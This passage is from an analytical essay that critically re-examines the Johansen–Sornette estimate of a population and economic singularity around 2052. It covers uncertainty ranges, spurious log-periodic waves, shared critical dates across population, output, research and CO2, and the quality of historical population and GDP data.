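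Johansen and Sornette also had a theoretical reason for including the cosine. A power law looks the same at every magnification, but some systems look the same only at certain magnifications, such as 2.7, 2.7² and 2.7³. Physicists call this property discrete scale invariance. In such systems the exponent is a complex number, and its imaginary part produces the cosine. Johansen and Sornette point to log-periodic waves in breaking materials, in equations for the formation of black holes and in stock prices before crashes, and suggest that such waves may help explain why populations and economies have cycles. This argument makes a log-periodic wave in world population conceivable but provides no mechanism for one. The coupled equations for population, capital and research produce smooth power laws without any wave.

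The new formula had two good solutions for population. The better one put the singularity in 2056, with p = 1.4 and ω = 6.3, and the other put it in 2079. The wave in the better solution was about 8 percent as large as the power-law term, and the root-mean-square error fell from 0.111 to 0.030.

That is a large improvement, though the printed numbers are not quite consistent. The error of 0.111 comes from a series that includes an extra estimate for October 1999, while the date 2056 comes from the series that ends in 1998. The constants for the better solution, with a again close to zero, give around 40 million people in the year 0. If the errors are in billions, that miss alone would produce a root-mean-square error of 0.06, twice the reported figure. A constant of 0.25 billion, as in the 2079 solution, would give close to the right population for the year 0, so the printed constant is probably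 a mistake.

### Where the ten years come from

Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit on seven variants of the series to see how much the answer depended on individual data points. They made six by removing one, two or three points from either the beginning or the end, and the seventh by adding the estimate that the population would reach 6 billion in October 1999.

| Period covered | Points | t_c | Exponent p | ω | Years from last point to t_c |
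|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1998 (original) | 18 | 2056 | 1.39 | 6.3 | 58 |
| 1000–1998 | 17 | 2053 | 1.35 | 6.2 | 55 |
| 1250–1998 | 16 | 2059 | 1.45 | 6.5 | 61 |
| 1500–1998 | 15 | 2058 | 1.43 | 6.5 | 60 |
| 0–1999.75 | 19 | 2062 | 1.46 | 6.5 | 62 |
| 0–1990 | 17 | 2043 | 1.24 | 5.8 | 53 |
| 0–1980 | 16 | 2043 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 63 |
| 0–1970 | 15 | 2034 | 1.20 | 4.9 | 64 |

They excluded the series ending in 1970 because its results differed too much from the others. The remaining seven dates run from 2043 to 2062, a range with a midpoint of 2052.5 and a half-width of 9.5 years, which gives 2052 ± 10. The other published uncertainties also match the half-widths of their ranges. For example, the exponents run from 1.24 to 1.46, and the paper gives 1.35 ± 0.11.

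The ten-year margin is half the distance between the earliest and latest of seven dates, and it has no probability attached. The seven series share most of their points, so they are far from independent. Including the series ending in 1970 would have given 2048 ± 14. The range also leaves out the 2079 solution for the original series.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, examined this method of estimating uncertainty in finance, where researchers also vary the start and end of a series and collect the resulting dates. They fitted a log-periodic curve to the 834 days before the 1987 crash of the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's stock index, and measured how quickly the fit worsened as they changed each combination of parameters. The most and least sensitive combinations differed by a factor of more than a billion. The critical time, t_c,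 was among the parameters that affected the fit least, because a change in the wave's phase can largely make up for a change in t_c. Small changes to the data therefore move the date a lot, and the spread of the resulting dates need not measure the real uncertainty.

They also generated 1,000 artificial log-periodic series with noise like that of the 1987 data. Averaged over the series, the estimated date converged on the true date about 60 trading days before it. For any one series, the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time remaining, so the 95 percent range began at the day the estimate was made. World population is a single series, and its data end about 58 years before the estimated date, so the same ratio would give a standard deviation of about 29 years. The noise in historical population estimates is different, so the result does not carry over exactly, but an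 uncertainty of that size seems more realistic than ten years.

### A date that recedes

The last column of the table points to a more serious problem, which is that the singularity is always between 53 and 64 years after the end of the data. The series ending in 1970, 1980, 1990, 1998 and late 1999 give critical times of 2034, 2043, 2043, 2056 and 2062. Between the first and last of these series, the end of the data moved almost 30 years later and the critical time moved 28 years later. Adding one data point, less than two years after the previous one, shifted the date from 2056 to 2062. Von Foerster's fit, with a simpler formula and data ending around 1958, had put the singularity 69 years ahead.

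The population growth rate peaked at about 2.1 percent around 1970, and each later estimate moved the curve's singularity to a later date. If the population were following a fixed curve towards a singularity, new data would instead narrow down the date, and the time left would shrink.

Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown as the start of the transition to a new regime. If so, the points after 1970 should not be used to date the singularity, because they come from the transition and no longer follow the power law. Yet Johansen and Sornette excluded the series ending in 1970, which was unaffected by the slowdown and gave a date of 2034. It is hard to treat the slowdown both as part of the wave, which would justify keeping the later data, and as the start of the transition, which would justify dropping them.

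### The Dow Jones fit

The other main support for a date near 2052 came from the Dow Jones index. Johansen and Sornette used about 2,500 monthly values from 1790 to 1999, with the values before 1896 reconstructed. Because the series was so long, they extended the formula to let the wave's frequency drift over time, which brought the number of adjustable constants to nine. Two of the new constants were the time scale and size of the drift.

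The search turned up many solutions of similar quality, so they added filters. The exponent had to lie between 0.2 and 0.7 and ω between 4.5 and 9, ranges taken from earlier fits to stock-market crashes. The time scale had to be at least a third of the interval from 1790 to t_c and at most roughly the whole interval. Five solutions passed, but most failed, some because ω was negative.

| t_c | Exponent | ω | Time scale (years) | Root-mean-square error |
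|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 171 | 0.23582 |
| 2046 | 0.36 | 5.3 | 240 | 0.23584 |
| 2067 | 0.42 | 6.8 | 122 | 0.23644 |
| 2009 | 0.61 | 5.5 | 188 | 0.27459 |
| 2007 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 206 | 0.27461 |

They chose 2053, which had the smallest error and the most typical parameters, and noted that it was close to the 2056 obtained from population. But the errors for 2053 and 2046 differ by less than one part in 10,000, and the error for 2067 is only 0.3 percent larger. They had earlier dismissed differences of a few percent as insignificant. By that standard, the Dow data fit 2046, 2053 and 2067 equally well. The match in frequency, 6.5 for the Dow and 6.3 for population, is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the filter accepted only values between 4.5 and 9.

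The exponents of t_c − t in this table are positive, so the curve for the Dow stays finite at the critical time and only its slope becomes infinite. The index would rise from around 11,000 at the start of 2000 to about 80 billion in 2053.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, defended such filters as a check that a fit is sensible. They argued that the smallest error doesn't reliably identify the best solution when the data are noisy and the formula is strongly nonlinear. They required the power of t_c − t to lie between 0 and 1, since a negative power would make prices infinite. Every population fit in the 2001 paper has a negative power. The rule comes from a theory of how investors behave, so the population fits don't contradict it, but any success the method has had on stock markets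 is weak support for using it on population.

### Is the wave real?

Narrowing the date from "some time between 2030 and 2080" to 2052 ± 10 depends entirely on the wave. The formula has seven adjustable constants (a, b, c, p, t_c, ω and φ), and the population series has 18 points. Johansen and Sornette argue in a note that only t_c, p and ω should count, because a, b and c come from solving three linear equations once the others are known, and they regard φ as a choice of time unit. However, solving those equations still chooses the values that fit best. All seven constants adjust to the data, which leaves 11 degrees of freedom to test the formula, or 8 in the shortest series.

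Adding a flexible wave will also improve the fit to almost any accelerating curve. Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026), in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, fitted log-periodic formulas to artificial data from several sources. The formula accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in a genuinely log-periodic series, but it did the same for a plain power law and for an S-shaped logistic curve. They recommend accepting a wave only if it meets four conditions:

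- The data cover at least three full cycles.
- The wave removes at least 10 percent of the squared error left by the plain power law.
- An F-statistic, which compares that reduction with the number of constants added, is at least 10.
- A spectral test puts the probability of getting such a regular wave from noise at 0.1 percent or less.

The original population series covers 3.6 cycles. The drop in error from 0.111 to 0.030 removes 93 percent of the squared error, and the F-statistic is about 47. These results are strong, but the F-test assumes that errors in different years are independent, and those in a smoothed historical series are not.

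For the spectral test, Johansen and Sornette subtracted the fitted trend, rescaled what was left and computed its Lomb periodogram, which is used to find regular waves in unevenly spaced data and has a peak at each frequency where a wave fits well. All eight series had their main peak at ω between 5.1 and 6.1, close to the fitted values, and Johansen and Sornette judged that seven of the eight peaks stood out clearly from the background.

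How high must a peak be to mean something? Huang, Johansen and colleagues (1999), in *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data*, give the standard formula. If one examines M independent frequencies in pure noise, the probability that the highest peak exceeds z is

1 − (1 − e^(−z))^M,

and a common choice is to set M equal to the number of data points. Applied to the eight population series, the formula gives these probabilities:

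| Period covered | Cycles | Height of peak | Probability from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1998 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 22% |
| 1000–1998 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 11% |
| 1250–1998 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 4% |
| 1500–1998 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 3% |
| 0–1999.75 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 19% |
| 0–1990 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 44% |
| 0–1980 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 42% |
| 0–1970 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 40% |

None comes near 0.1 percent, and no series this short could. The highest possible peak is about half the number of points, so even a perfect wave sampled at 18 points would score 0.2 percent. But the original series' peak is less than half that maximum height. The two series with fairly convincing peaks cover fewer than three cycles, and noise would produce peaks like those in the series with three or more cycles at least about one time in five. The count of cycles also depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0, because the next data point is the year 1000,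 two thirds of a cycle later.

These probabilities are probably too low. Zhou and Sornette, in *Statistical Significance of Periodicity and Log-Periodicity with Heavy-Tailed Correlated Noise*, simulated many kinds of noise and found that false peaks are much more common when the noise is persistent, meaning that high values tend to follow high values. Errors in population estimates are likely to be persistent, since historians interpolate between a few well-documented dates. Feigenbaum (2001), in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, points out that the periodogram is not an independent check, because it uses the date and trend obtained from the fit. One should expect a peak at the frequency of the wave that was fitted.

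### How smoothing can create a wave

The objection most relevant to population comes from work that Johansen and Sornette had co-written. Huang and colleagues showed that two ordinary steps in handling data can together produce log-periodic waves from noise. One is to take samples evenly spaced in the logarithm of time, so that they crowd together towards one end. The other is to smooth the data or add them up into a running total. Adding up noise suppresses its fast fluctuations and leaves the slow ones, and the length of the series limits how slow they can be, so the result looks like a wave with one or two cycles.

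Of 1,000 artificial series of 100 points each, generated by a process with no wave in it, 99.4 percent passed the standard test for a wave at the 99 percent level. Most of the false waves had one or two cycles, but the chance of getting up to 2.5 was still about 10 percent. Huang and colleagues found that this mechanism could explain nearly all the log-periodicity in 27 earthquake aftershock sequences in California.

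The population series has both ingredients. Its first estimates are for the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500, and by the late twentieth century they come every ten years or less. Population is also a running total of births minus deaths. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression, which smooths them further. This mechanism usually produces fewer than the 3.6 cycles found in the full series, but it could produce the 2.3 cycles found since 1500. An obvious check, which the 2001 paper does not include, would be to generate artificial populations that follow a plain power law, sample and smooth them in the same way, and count how often a wave appears.

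### The dispute over stock markets

Researchers have tested log-periodic waves much more thoroughly in stock prices, where there are thousands of data points. Feigenbaum, in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, studied the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987. He used daily changes because price levels carry over from one day to the next, so a chance run of gains followed by a run of losses can look like a cycle. With data from January 1980 to September 1987, the wave was about as strong as the strongest of 20 simulated random walks, which makes it borderline significant. Without the last year or so of data, five of the 20 random walks had a stronger wave. As with population, the estimated critical time stayed just ahead of the end of the data. The shortened series ended on 5 June 1986, and the best fit to it put the critical time at 19 June 1986,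 16 months before the actual crash.

He also fitted the formula successfully to the months before an insignificant fall of less than 1 percent in December 1985.

Sornette and Johansen answered that the data closest to a critical point carry the most information about it, so throwing away the last 15 percent defeats the purpose. They would have rejected the 1985 fit because its exponent, 3.53, was far outside their accepted range. In their own tests, six of 50 randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow gave fits that met their criteria, and all six came before the crashes of 1929, 1962 or 1987. Only two of 1,000 artificial series from GARCH, a standard model of market volatility, met the criteria.

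Feigenbaum replied that the GARCH test rules out only one model of how prices move, and one that is known to do badly around crashes. He had dropped the last year to find out whether the wave ran through the whole period, as the theory requires, not to measure the date. He also suspected that the criteria produced the agreement between fits, since a filter that accepts only certain frequencies will always yield similar ones. The random stretches of the Dow are the best evidence on the other side, though six successes before three crashes is a small number.

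Feigenbaum had suggested that adding up random changes might create false waves. Sornette and Johansen responded that this happens only when samples become more frequent towards t_c, which is not true of daily or weekly stock prices. But the population series does have more frequent samples towards t_c, so their defence of the stock-market results casts doubt on the population result.

They also said they would not have trusted a forecast made as far ahead as the one from Feigenbaum's shortened series, which ended with about 18 percent of the time between its start and the crash remaining. The Dow series that gave 2053 ran from 1790 to 1999, with 20 percent of the time between 1790 and 2053 remaining.

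## Do world output and research follow the same curve as population?

The coupled model predicts that population and output will become infinite on the same date, and that the divergence exponent of output will be one higher than that of population. If population follows 1/(t_c − t), for example, output should follow 1/(t_c − t)². The curve that Johansen and Sornette fitted to world output is not the one their model implies, although they believed that their results confirmed the common date.

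### A power law in the logarithm of output

They used the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the past two thousand years. As with the stock indices, they fitted a power law to the logarithm of output, whereas the coupled model implies a power law in output itself.

The table compares two curves for output Y, each set at 1 and growing at 4 percent a year 50 years before the critical date t_c. In the model's simplest case, Y is proportional to 1/(t_c − t)². On the other curve, ln Y equals 100/(t_c − t) plus a constant.

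| Years left | Growth, power law in Y | Output | Growth, power law in ln Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 4% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| 25 | 8% | 4 | 16% | 7.4 |
| 12.5 | 16% | 16 | 64% | 403 |

The choice of curve also changes the singularity date estimated from the same data. If growth rises from 2 to 4 percent over 50 years, a power law in Y puts the singularity another 50 years away, because growth doubles when the remaining time halves. Under the power law in ln Y, growth doubles when the remaining time falls by a factor of only 1.41, so the singularity is another 121 years away.

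The shape of the line on the plot that Johansen and Sornette used also depends on the unit of output. Counting in millions of dollars instead of billions adds 6.9 to the logarithm of output, which bends the line. With t_c at 2050 and output of roughly 103 billion dollars in AD 1 and 16,300 billion in 1973, the average slope between those years is 0.23 in billions and 0.11 in millions. A power law in output itself doesn't have this problem, because a change of unit only multiplies the constant in front.

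Johansen and Sornette fitted world output using only dates chosen in advance, rather than estimating a date from the data, and printed no exponents for those fits. Their estimated economic dates all come from stock indices. Output and its logarithm would become infinite at the same time, so a fit to the logarithm could in principle find the right date, but only if the logarithm followed a power law. The GDP fits therefore do not support the claim of a common date near 2052.

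They also mention a plot by the economist Robin Hanson that does use output itself. With t_c set at 2050 in advance, the points lay on a reasonably straight line with some oscillations. But Hanson himself modeled the same history as a sum of three exponentials, which has no singularity. The exponentials represent hunting, farming and industry, and each grows over a hundred times faster than the one before.

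### Population and output from AD 1 to 1973

Korotayev and Malkov fitted both a simple hyperbola and a squared one to each series, using the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for AD 1 to 1973. The last two columns of the table below compare each curve's value for AD 1 with Maddison's estimate.

| Series | Curve | t_c | R² | Curve in AD 1 | Maddison in AD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1/(t_c − t) | 2014 | 0.9991 | 81 million | 231 million |
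| Population | 1/(t_c − t)² | 2065 | 0.9963 | 8 million | 231 million |
| Output | 1/(t_c − t) | 1987 | 0.9956 | $115 billion | $103 billion |
| Output | 1/(t_c − t)² | 2005.56 | 0.9986 | $4 billion | $103 billion |

Each series fits best with the exponent that the model's simplest case predicts, 1 for population and 2 for output. Korotayev and Malkov joke that with these figures von Foerster could have announced an economic doomsday for Saturday, 23 July 2005.

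The squared curve's higher R² is weaker evidence for it than it appears. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. Recent data dominate it, as they did Johansen and Sornette's fits, so a curve can be far off for the ancient world and still have an R² above 0.99. The squared curve underestimates output in AD 1 by a factor of 24, while the simple hyperbola, which has the lower R², overestimates it by only 12 percent.

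In the model, only output above subsistence follows a squared hyperbola, and subsistence accounts for 99 percent of output in AD 1. Total output should therefore have grown in step with population for most of the past two thousand years. It should have approached the squared curve only as people became richer, so an exponent of 2 describes only the industrial era.

Squaring the hyperbola moves the date at which the population curve becomes infinite from 2014 to 2065, yet lowers R² by only 0.003. Johansen and Sornette's first fits were inconclusive because of the same trade-off between exponent and date. The squared curve is clearly worse, since it leaves four times as much variation unexplained. But if the exponent can take any value between 1 and 2, the date can fall almost anywhere between 2014 and 2065, including 2052.

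### Can the two series share a date?

The model requires population and output to have the same critical date, but their best dates, 2014 and 2005.56, are more than eight years apart. Changing the exponent moves either date considerably, so this gap alone may not rule out a shared date. The model also fixes the difference between the two exponents, so one can check whether any shared date gives that difference.

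Between 1950 and 1973, population rises by a factor of 1.56 on its best-fitting curve and output by a factor of 2.91. For each possible common date, those two factors determine the exponents:

| Common date | Population exponent | Output exponent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.72 | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| 2005.56 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| 2014 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| 2052 | 1.74 | 4.18 | 2.44 |

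The exponent for output should exceed the exponent for population by 1, which happens only if the common date is around 2000. With a singularity in 2052, output would need an exponent of 4.2, far above the 2.7 that the model allows for a population exponent of 1.7. A 2052 date therefore fits output growth badly over the 23 years checked, but those years were an exceptional postwar boom, so this check can't rule out a common date in general.

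Korotayev and Malkov also have a test that doesn't require a date. In their equations, population and surplus per head rise in step, so plotting one against the other should give a straight line. For 1820 to 1958, the fit has an R² above 0.996. This is the best evidence for the coupling, and it suggests that the disagreement over dates comes largely from the boom that followed, when incomes rose faster than population. But the fit still has an R² of 0.98 for AD 1 to 2002, even though population had stopped following the hyperbola long before 2002. The two variables can therefore move together without heading for a singularity, and any two series that both rise steeply will correlate to some extent.

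They also ran their equations forward from AD 1 in yearly steps, which forces both variables to become infinite on the same date, and reported an R² of 0.9986 for output and 0.992 for population. The constants they print can't have produced these fits, which would otherwise strongly support a common date. With the printed values, the ratio of surplus per head to population grows by a steady 0.25 percent a year, and both variables become infinite around 1601.

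More recent data have not changed the reported exponents. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) give exponents of 1 for population from the year 1000 to 2020 and 2 for world output from 700 to 2018. They derive the population curve from an equation in which growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, about L²/2 for L people. Because they chose pairs to reproduce the known hyperbola, the derivation is more a possible explanation of the exponent than a new test of it.

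### Publications, patents and research spending

The evidence for research is thinner. Johansen and Sornette fitted no data series for R&D spending, researchers, patents or publications. They cite a study by the bibliometrician A. F. J. van Raan and summarise it as showing that scientific production in Europe has accelerated much faster than exponentially since the sixteenth century.

Van Raan sorted the references in papers from 1998 by the age of the work cited. He found growth of around 10 percent a year from 1800 to the mid-1990s, as Bornmann and Mutz (2014) report in *Growth rates of modern science*. That is very fast, but growth at a constant 10 percent is exponential, so it has no critical date.

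Bornmann and Mutz repeated the exercise with 755 million references in papers published from 1980 to 2012. This time growth did accelerate, from 0.45 percent a year before about 1750 to 2.35 percent until the 1920s and 8.1 percent until 2000. But references are a biased measure because scientists lose interest in old work, which makes the older literature look smaller than it was and growth look faster. When they counted the papers themselves for 1980 to 2012, they found growth of only 3 percent a year, although their database covered just part of the literature.

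With Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in a later *Growth rates of modern science*, they avoided the bias by counting publications directly in four databases, one of which goes back to the seventeenth century. The cumulative number of publications grew as follows:

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
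| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

If these numbers were approaching a singularity in 2052, they would have grown 4.6 times as fast in the middle of the last period as in the middle of the first, whatever the exponent. They grew 1.8 times as fast, and growth in the nineteenth century was faster than in either period.

These counts agree better with the older view of the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. Price (1965) estimated that science had grown a little less than a millionfold in nearly 300 years, far more than any population explosion, and attributed this growth to old science leading to new science. A millionfold increase in 300 years is 20 doublings of 15 years each, or 4.7 percent a year.

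Publications measure knowledge only roughly, since a paper may contain a great discovery or almost nothing. But if A does grow exponentially, population in the coupled model grows only as a double exponential, which has no singularity and therefore no critical date.

Patents are the only technology series with a fitted singularity date near those for population. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) studied US patents from 1835 to 2010. They assumed that inventors combine pairs of old inventions to make new ones, which would make the number of inventions grow hyperbolically. Growth after 1980 was nearly hyperbolic, with an exponent of 0.87 and a singularity in 2027. But it had been exponential during the industrial revolution and slower than exponential for most of the period from then to 1980. Solé and his co-authors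 warn that it is hard to decide which part of the series to fit, because changes at the patent office affect the numbers. Bellina and colleagues also studied US patents and described growth since 1900 as exponential throughout. The number of distinct technology codes, which measures how many kinds of invention exist, rose only linearly up to 1980.

World totals for research spending are available only for recent years. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *End of Year Edition* (2025) estimates that spending rose from about 1 trillion dollars in 2000 to over 2.75 trillion in 2023, after inflation, or 4.5 percent a year. A singularity in 2052 would require annual growth of about 6.4 percent by 2024, but the report's figures imply growth of 3.2 percent between 2023 and 2024, from 2.78 trillion to 2.87 trillion. One year proves little, and I would not expect two decades of data to reveal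 a curve that took centuries to develop.

The model also assumes that a fixed share of labour and capital goes into research. In WIPO's figures, research spending rose from under 1.5 percent of world output in 2000 to nearly 2 percent in 2023, which should have made knowledge accelerate faster than the equations imply. The share has stopped rising in the richer countries. According to the OECD's *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026), research spending was 2.7 percent of its members' output in 2024, the same as in 2020. *The Memory of Science* (2016) gives growth rates in the number of researchers by country from 1997 to 2012, but it fits an exponential to each country, and 16 years are too few to tell an exponential from a hyperbola.

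### Carbon dioxide as a proxy

Hüsler and Sornette turned to atmospheric carbon dioxide, which has a longer and better record. In their version of the coupled model, emissions are proportional to output divided by some power of technology, because better technology is cleaner. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air is then roughly proportional to total past emissions. For both carbon dioxide and population, they compared a power law with an exponential, allowing each a constant background level.

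| Series | Period | t_c | Exponent | Compared with an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1850–1965 | 1988 | 0.5 | Better |
| Carbon dioxide | 1850–1954 | 2304 | 1.5 | Equally good |
| Carbon dioxide | 1959–2009 | 2132 | 1.4 | Equally good |
| Carbon dioxide | 1850–2009 | 2129 | 3.0 | 12% less squared error |

The evidence for acceleration comes from the whole period. The growth rate in the exponential fit more than doubled, from 0.66 percent a year in the early data to 1.6 percent in the later data, and a single exponential can't reproduce that increase. Hüsler and Sornette call the power law the clear winner, but that overstates a 12 percent reduction in squared error from a formula with one more adjustable constant. They concede that joining the two records is not fully justified, since the early data come from ice cores and the later data from air samples.

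The critical dates are a bigger problem for the model. Hüsler and Sornette state that coupled variables must share a critical time, yet their fits put population's in 1988 and carbon dioxide's in 2129. The fitted exponents also conflict with the theory. The model makes output's exponent one higher than population's, and adding up emissions over time lowers the exponent by one. Carbon dioxide's exponent therefore can't be higher than population's unless technology gets dirtier as it improves. In the fits, it is three to six times as high as population's.

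They suggest that population may have met its physical limits first, while emissions carried on. This could explain why the two series diverged after the 1960s, but not why a population fit that stops in 1965 gives a date 141 years earlier. They also suggest that population follows a power law so drawn out that it looks exponential. That fits the years since 1970, for which they get a singularity in 3939, but not the sharp acceleration before 1970.

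The 2011 paper found no sign that the acceleration was abating. A follow-up from Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014), found that growth in atmospheric carbon dioxide accelerated until 1990 and then decelerated. The fit that gave 2129 therefore includes almost twenty years of data from after the growth began to decelerate.

Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence about how research grows, because the follow-up uses emissions as a proxy for technology. A country can burn more coal without inventing anything, and inventions such as solar panels add to knowledge while reducing emissions.

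### Dates from lists of events

Johansen and Sornette found one more piece of support while their paper was in proof. Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou had taken 14 dates of major economic crises in Western civilisation, from the Neolithic around 6500 BC to the United States in 1975, and found that the intervals shrank by a ratio of 1.32 towards a critical time of 2080 ± 30. Johansen and Sornette thought the agreement with 2052 ± 10 striking. However, the ranges overlap only between 2050 and 2062, and the dates don't quite follow the stated ratio. With the critical time at 2080, getting from the first crisis to the last takes about 16 steps of 1.32, but 14 dates give only 13 intervals, so the pattern would require roughly three more crises than the list contains.

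Lists of historical milestones tend to give a singularity date soon after they are compiled. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis* fits hyperbolas to two lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, compiled independently in the early 2000s. The fits are almost perfect and give singularity dates of 2029 and 2027. He takes this as evidence of a real law and expects evolution to slow down after the singularity. But people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. A historian who picked the same number of milestones from the last hundred years, the last thousand and the last ten thousand would get a similar curve whether or not history had accelerated.

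## Does the acceleration survive better data and statistics?

Every curve in the previous sections depends on estimates of population and output for centuries when hardly anyone kept count. If those estimates are poor, a good fit may only reflect the assumptions behind them.

### How historians estimate ancient populations

Censuses survive from a few ancient states. For other places, historians estimate how many people a square kilometre could feed under a given kind of farming or foraging, and multiply that by the inhabited area. The ecologist Edward Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gave him one million people in 300,000 BC. Kremer used this figure, as did Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), a statistical study of world output.

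For later dates, both relied on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, objects to how economists use it, arguing that its figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries and that anyone who relies on them misses the better estimates made since. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, which is a problem for studying how population and the economy affect each other. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

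Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent, largely because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. De Long (1998) points out in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* that this agreement doesn't make the totals correct. HYDE, a database of past population and land use, lists estimated errors of 1 percent for 2000, 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. It gives no probabilities for these ranges.

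An error much smaller than 75 percent is enough to remove the acceleration between 10,000 BC and 1500. The table uses Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, and varies only the population in AD 1.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million (Maddison) | 0.041% | 0.041% |
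| 298 million (Kremer plus 75%) | 0.043% | 0.024% |

With Maddison's estimate, average growth was the same in both periods. The population data therefore can't show that growth was accelerating before 1500.

### Did output and population ever give separate evidence?

De Long's output series, which Johansen and Sornette used, is even less direct. Maddison had estimated world income per head only from 1820. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per head. He assumed the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to calculate income per head from population growth back to one million BC. He then multiplied by population to get world output.

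De Long's output figures before 1820 add no information to the population figures. Johansen and Sornette treated population and output as two series pointing to the same date, but output could count as separate evidence only for the last 180 years. De Long's early figures also cannot test the coupled model, because it makes population growth proportional to income, and De Long assumed something very similar to estimate the incomes.

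He also adjusted for new goods. About three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so in his preferred series he multiplied the growth of income per head since 1800 by four. He called this "somewhat arbitrary". The adjustment raises the growth of world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold. Roodman objects that products improved before 1800 too, so an adjustment that starts in 1800 exaggerates the acceleration.

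Roodman built a different series, setting income per head at $400 in 10,000 BC and using Maddison's estimates for AD 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. Between those dates he assumed that income per head rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per head falls between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land. Any series of this kind mostly tracks population until the last few centuries.

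### Three growth modes instead of one curve

The same history can also fit a model in which growth is usually steady and occasionally jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted world output since two million BC with a sum of exponentials. A sum of four had an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which had a singularity in 2004. But the third exponential, which doubled every 58 years, did not correspond to any obvious kind of economy. Hanson thought it was only there to make the industrial revolution gradual enough.

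In the version he preferred, he used three exponentials and combined each successive pair, x and y, as

(x^k + y^k)^(1/k).

With k = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A large k makes the faster mode take over abruptly, and a k close to zero makes the transition very slow. The average error was 1.7 percent.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | k for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | none |
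| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson's modes fit better than the hyperbola partly because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. They also depend on doubtful data. Hanson used De Long's preferred series, with its extra factor of four, and replaced Deevey's population figures with newer ones. One of these, from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, put the population around 750,000 BC at half a million, but Roodman found that multiplying Weiss's estimates of population density and area gives 9.65 million. With the corrected figure, the number of hunters would have had to fall by more than half before farming began, instead of growing exponentially.

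Hanson's three modes never reach a singularity, but Roodman points out that an endless series of faster modes can. If every mode lasted for eight doublings and grew 150 times as fast as the one before, industry would last 50 years, the next mode four months and the one after that less than a day. Infinitely many modes would then fit into a little over half a century. Hanson himself expected only perhaps one more transition within a century, to an economy that doubles every week or two.

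### A break around 1700

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, keeps the hyperbola but only for the last three centuries. He starts from

dL/dt = L/T + L²/C.

The first term gives steady exponential growth at the rate 1/T and dominates while the population is small. The second term is the familiar feedback, which makes growth hyperbolic as the population gets larger.

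No single pair of values for T and C fits all the data, so Yakovenko uses two pairs. Up to about 1693, T is 2,800 years, C is 1,090 billion person-years and the singularity is in 3130. After that, T is 593 years, C is 263 billion person-years and the singularity is in 2030, though he smooths it into a peak. If the earlier curve had continued, there would be 0.8 billion people today.

With the exponential term, Yakovenko's equation gives growth of 0.036 percent a year in 5000 BC, close to the 0.034 percent in Kremer's data, whereas Kremer's line implied far too little. The break is more damaging to the forecasts. Somebody who fitted the curve in 1690, with the same data, would have put the singularity 1,100 years later than the later curve does. If the constants changed once, they could change again, so a date that assumes they won't deserves little confidence.

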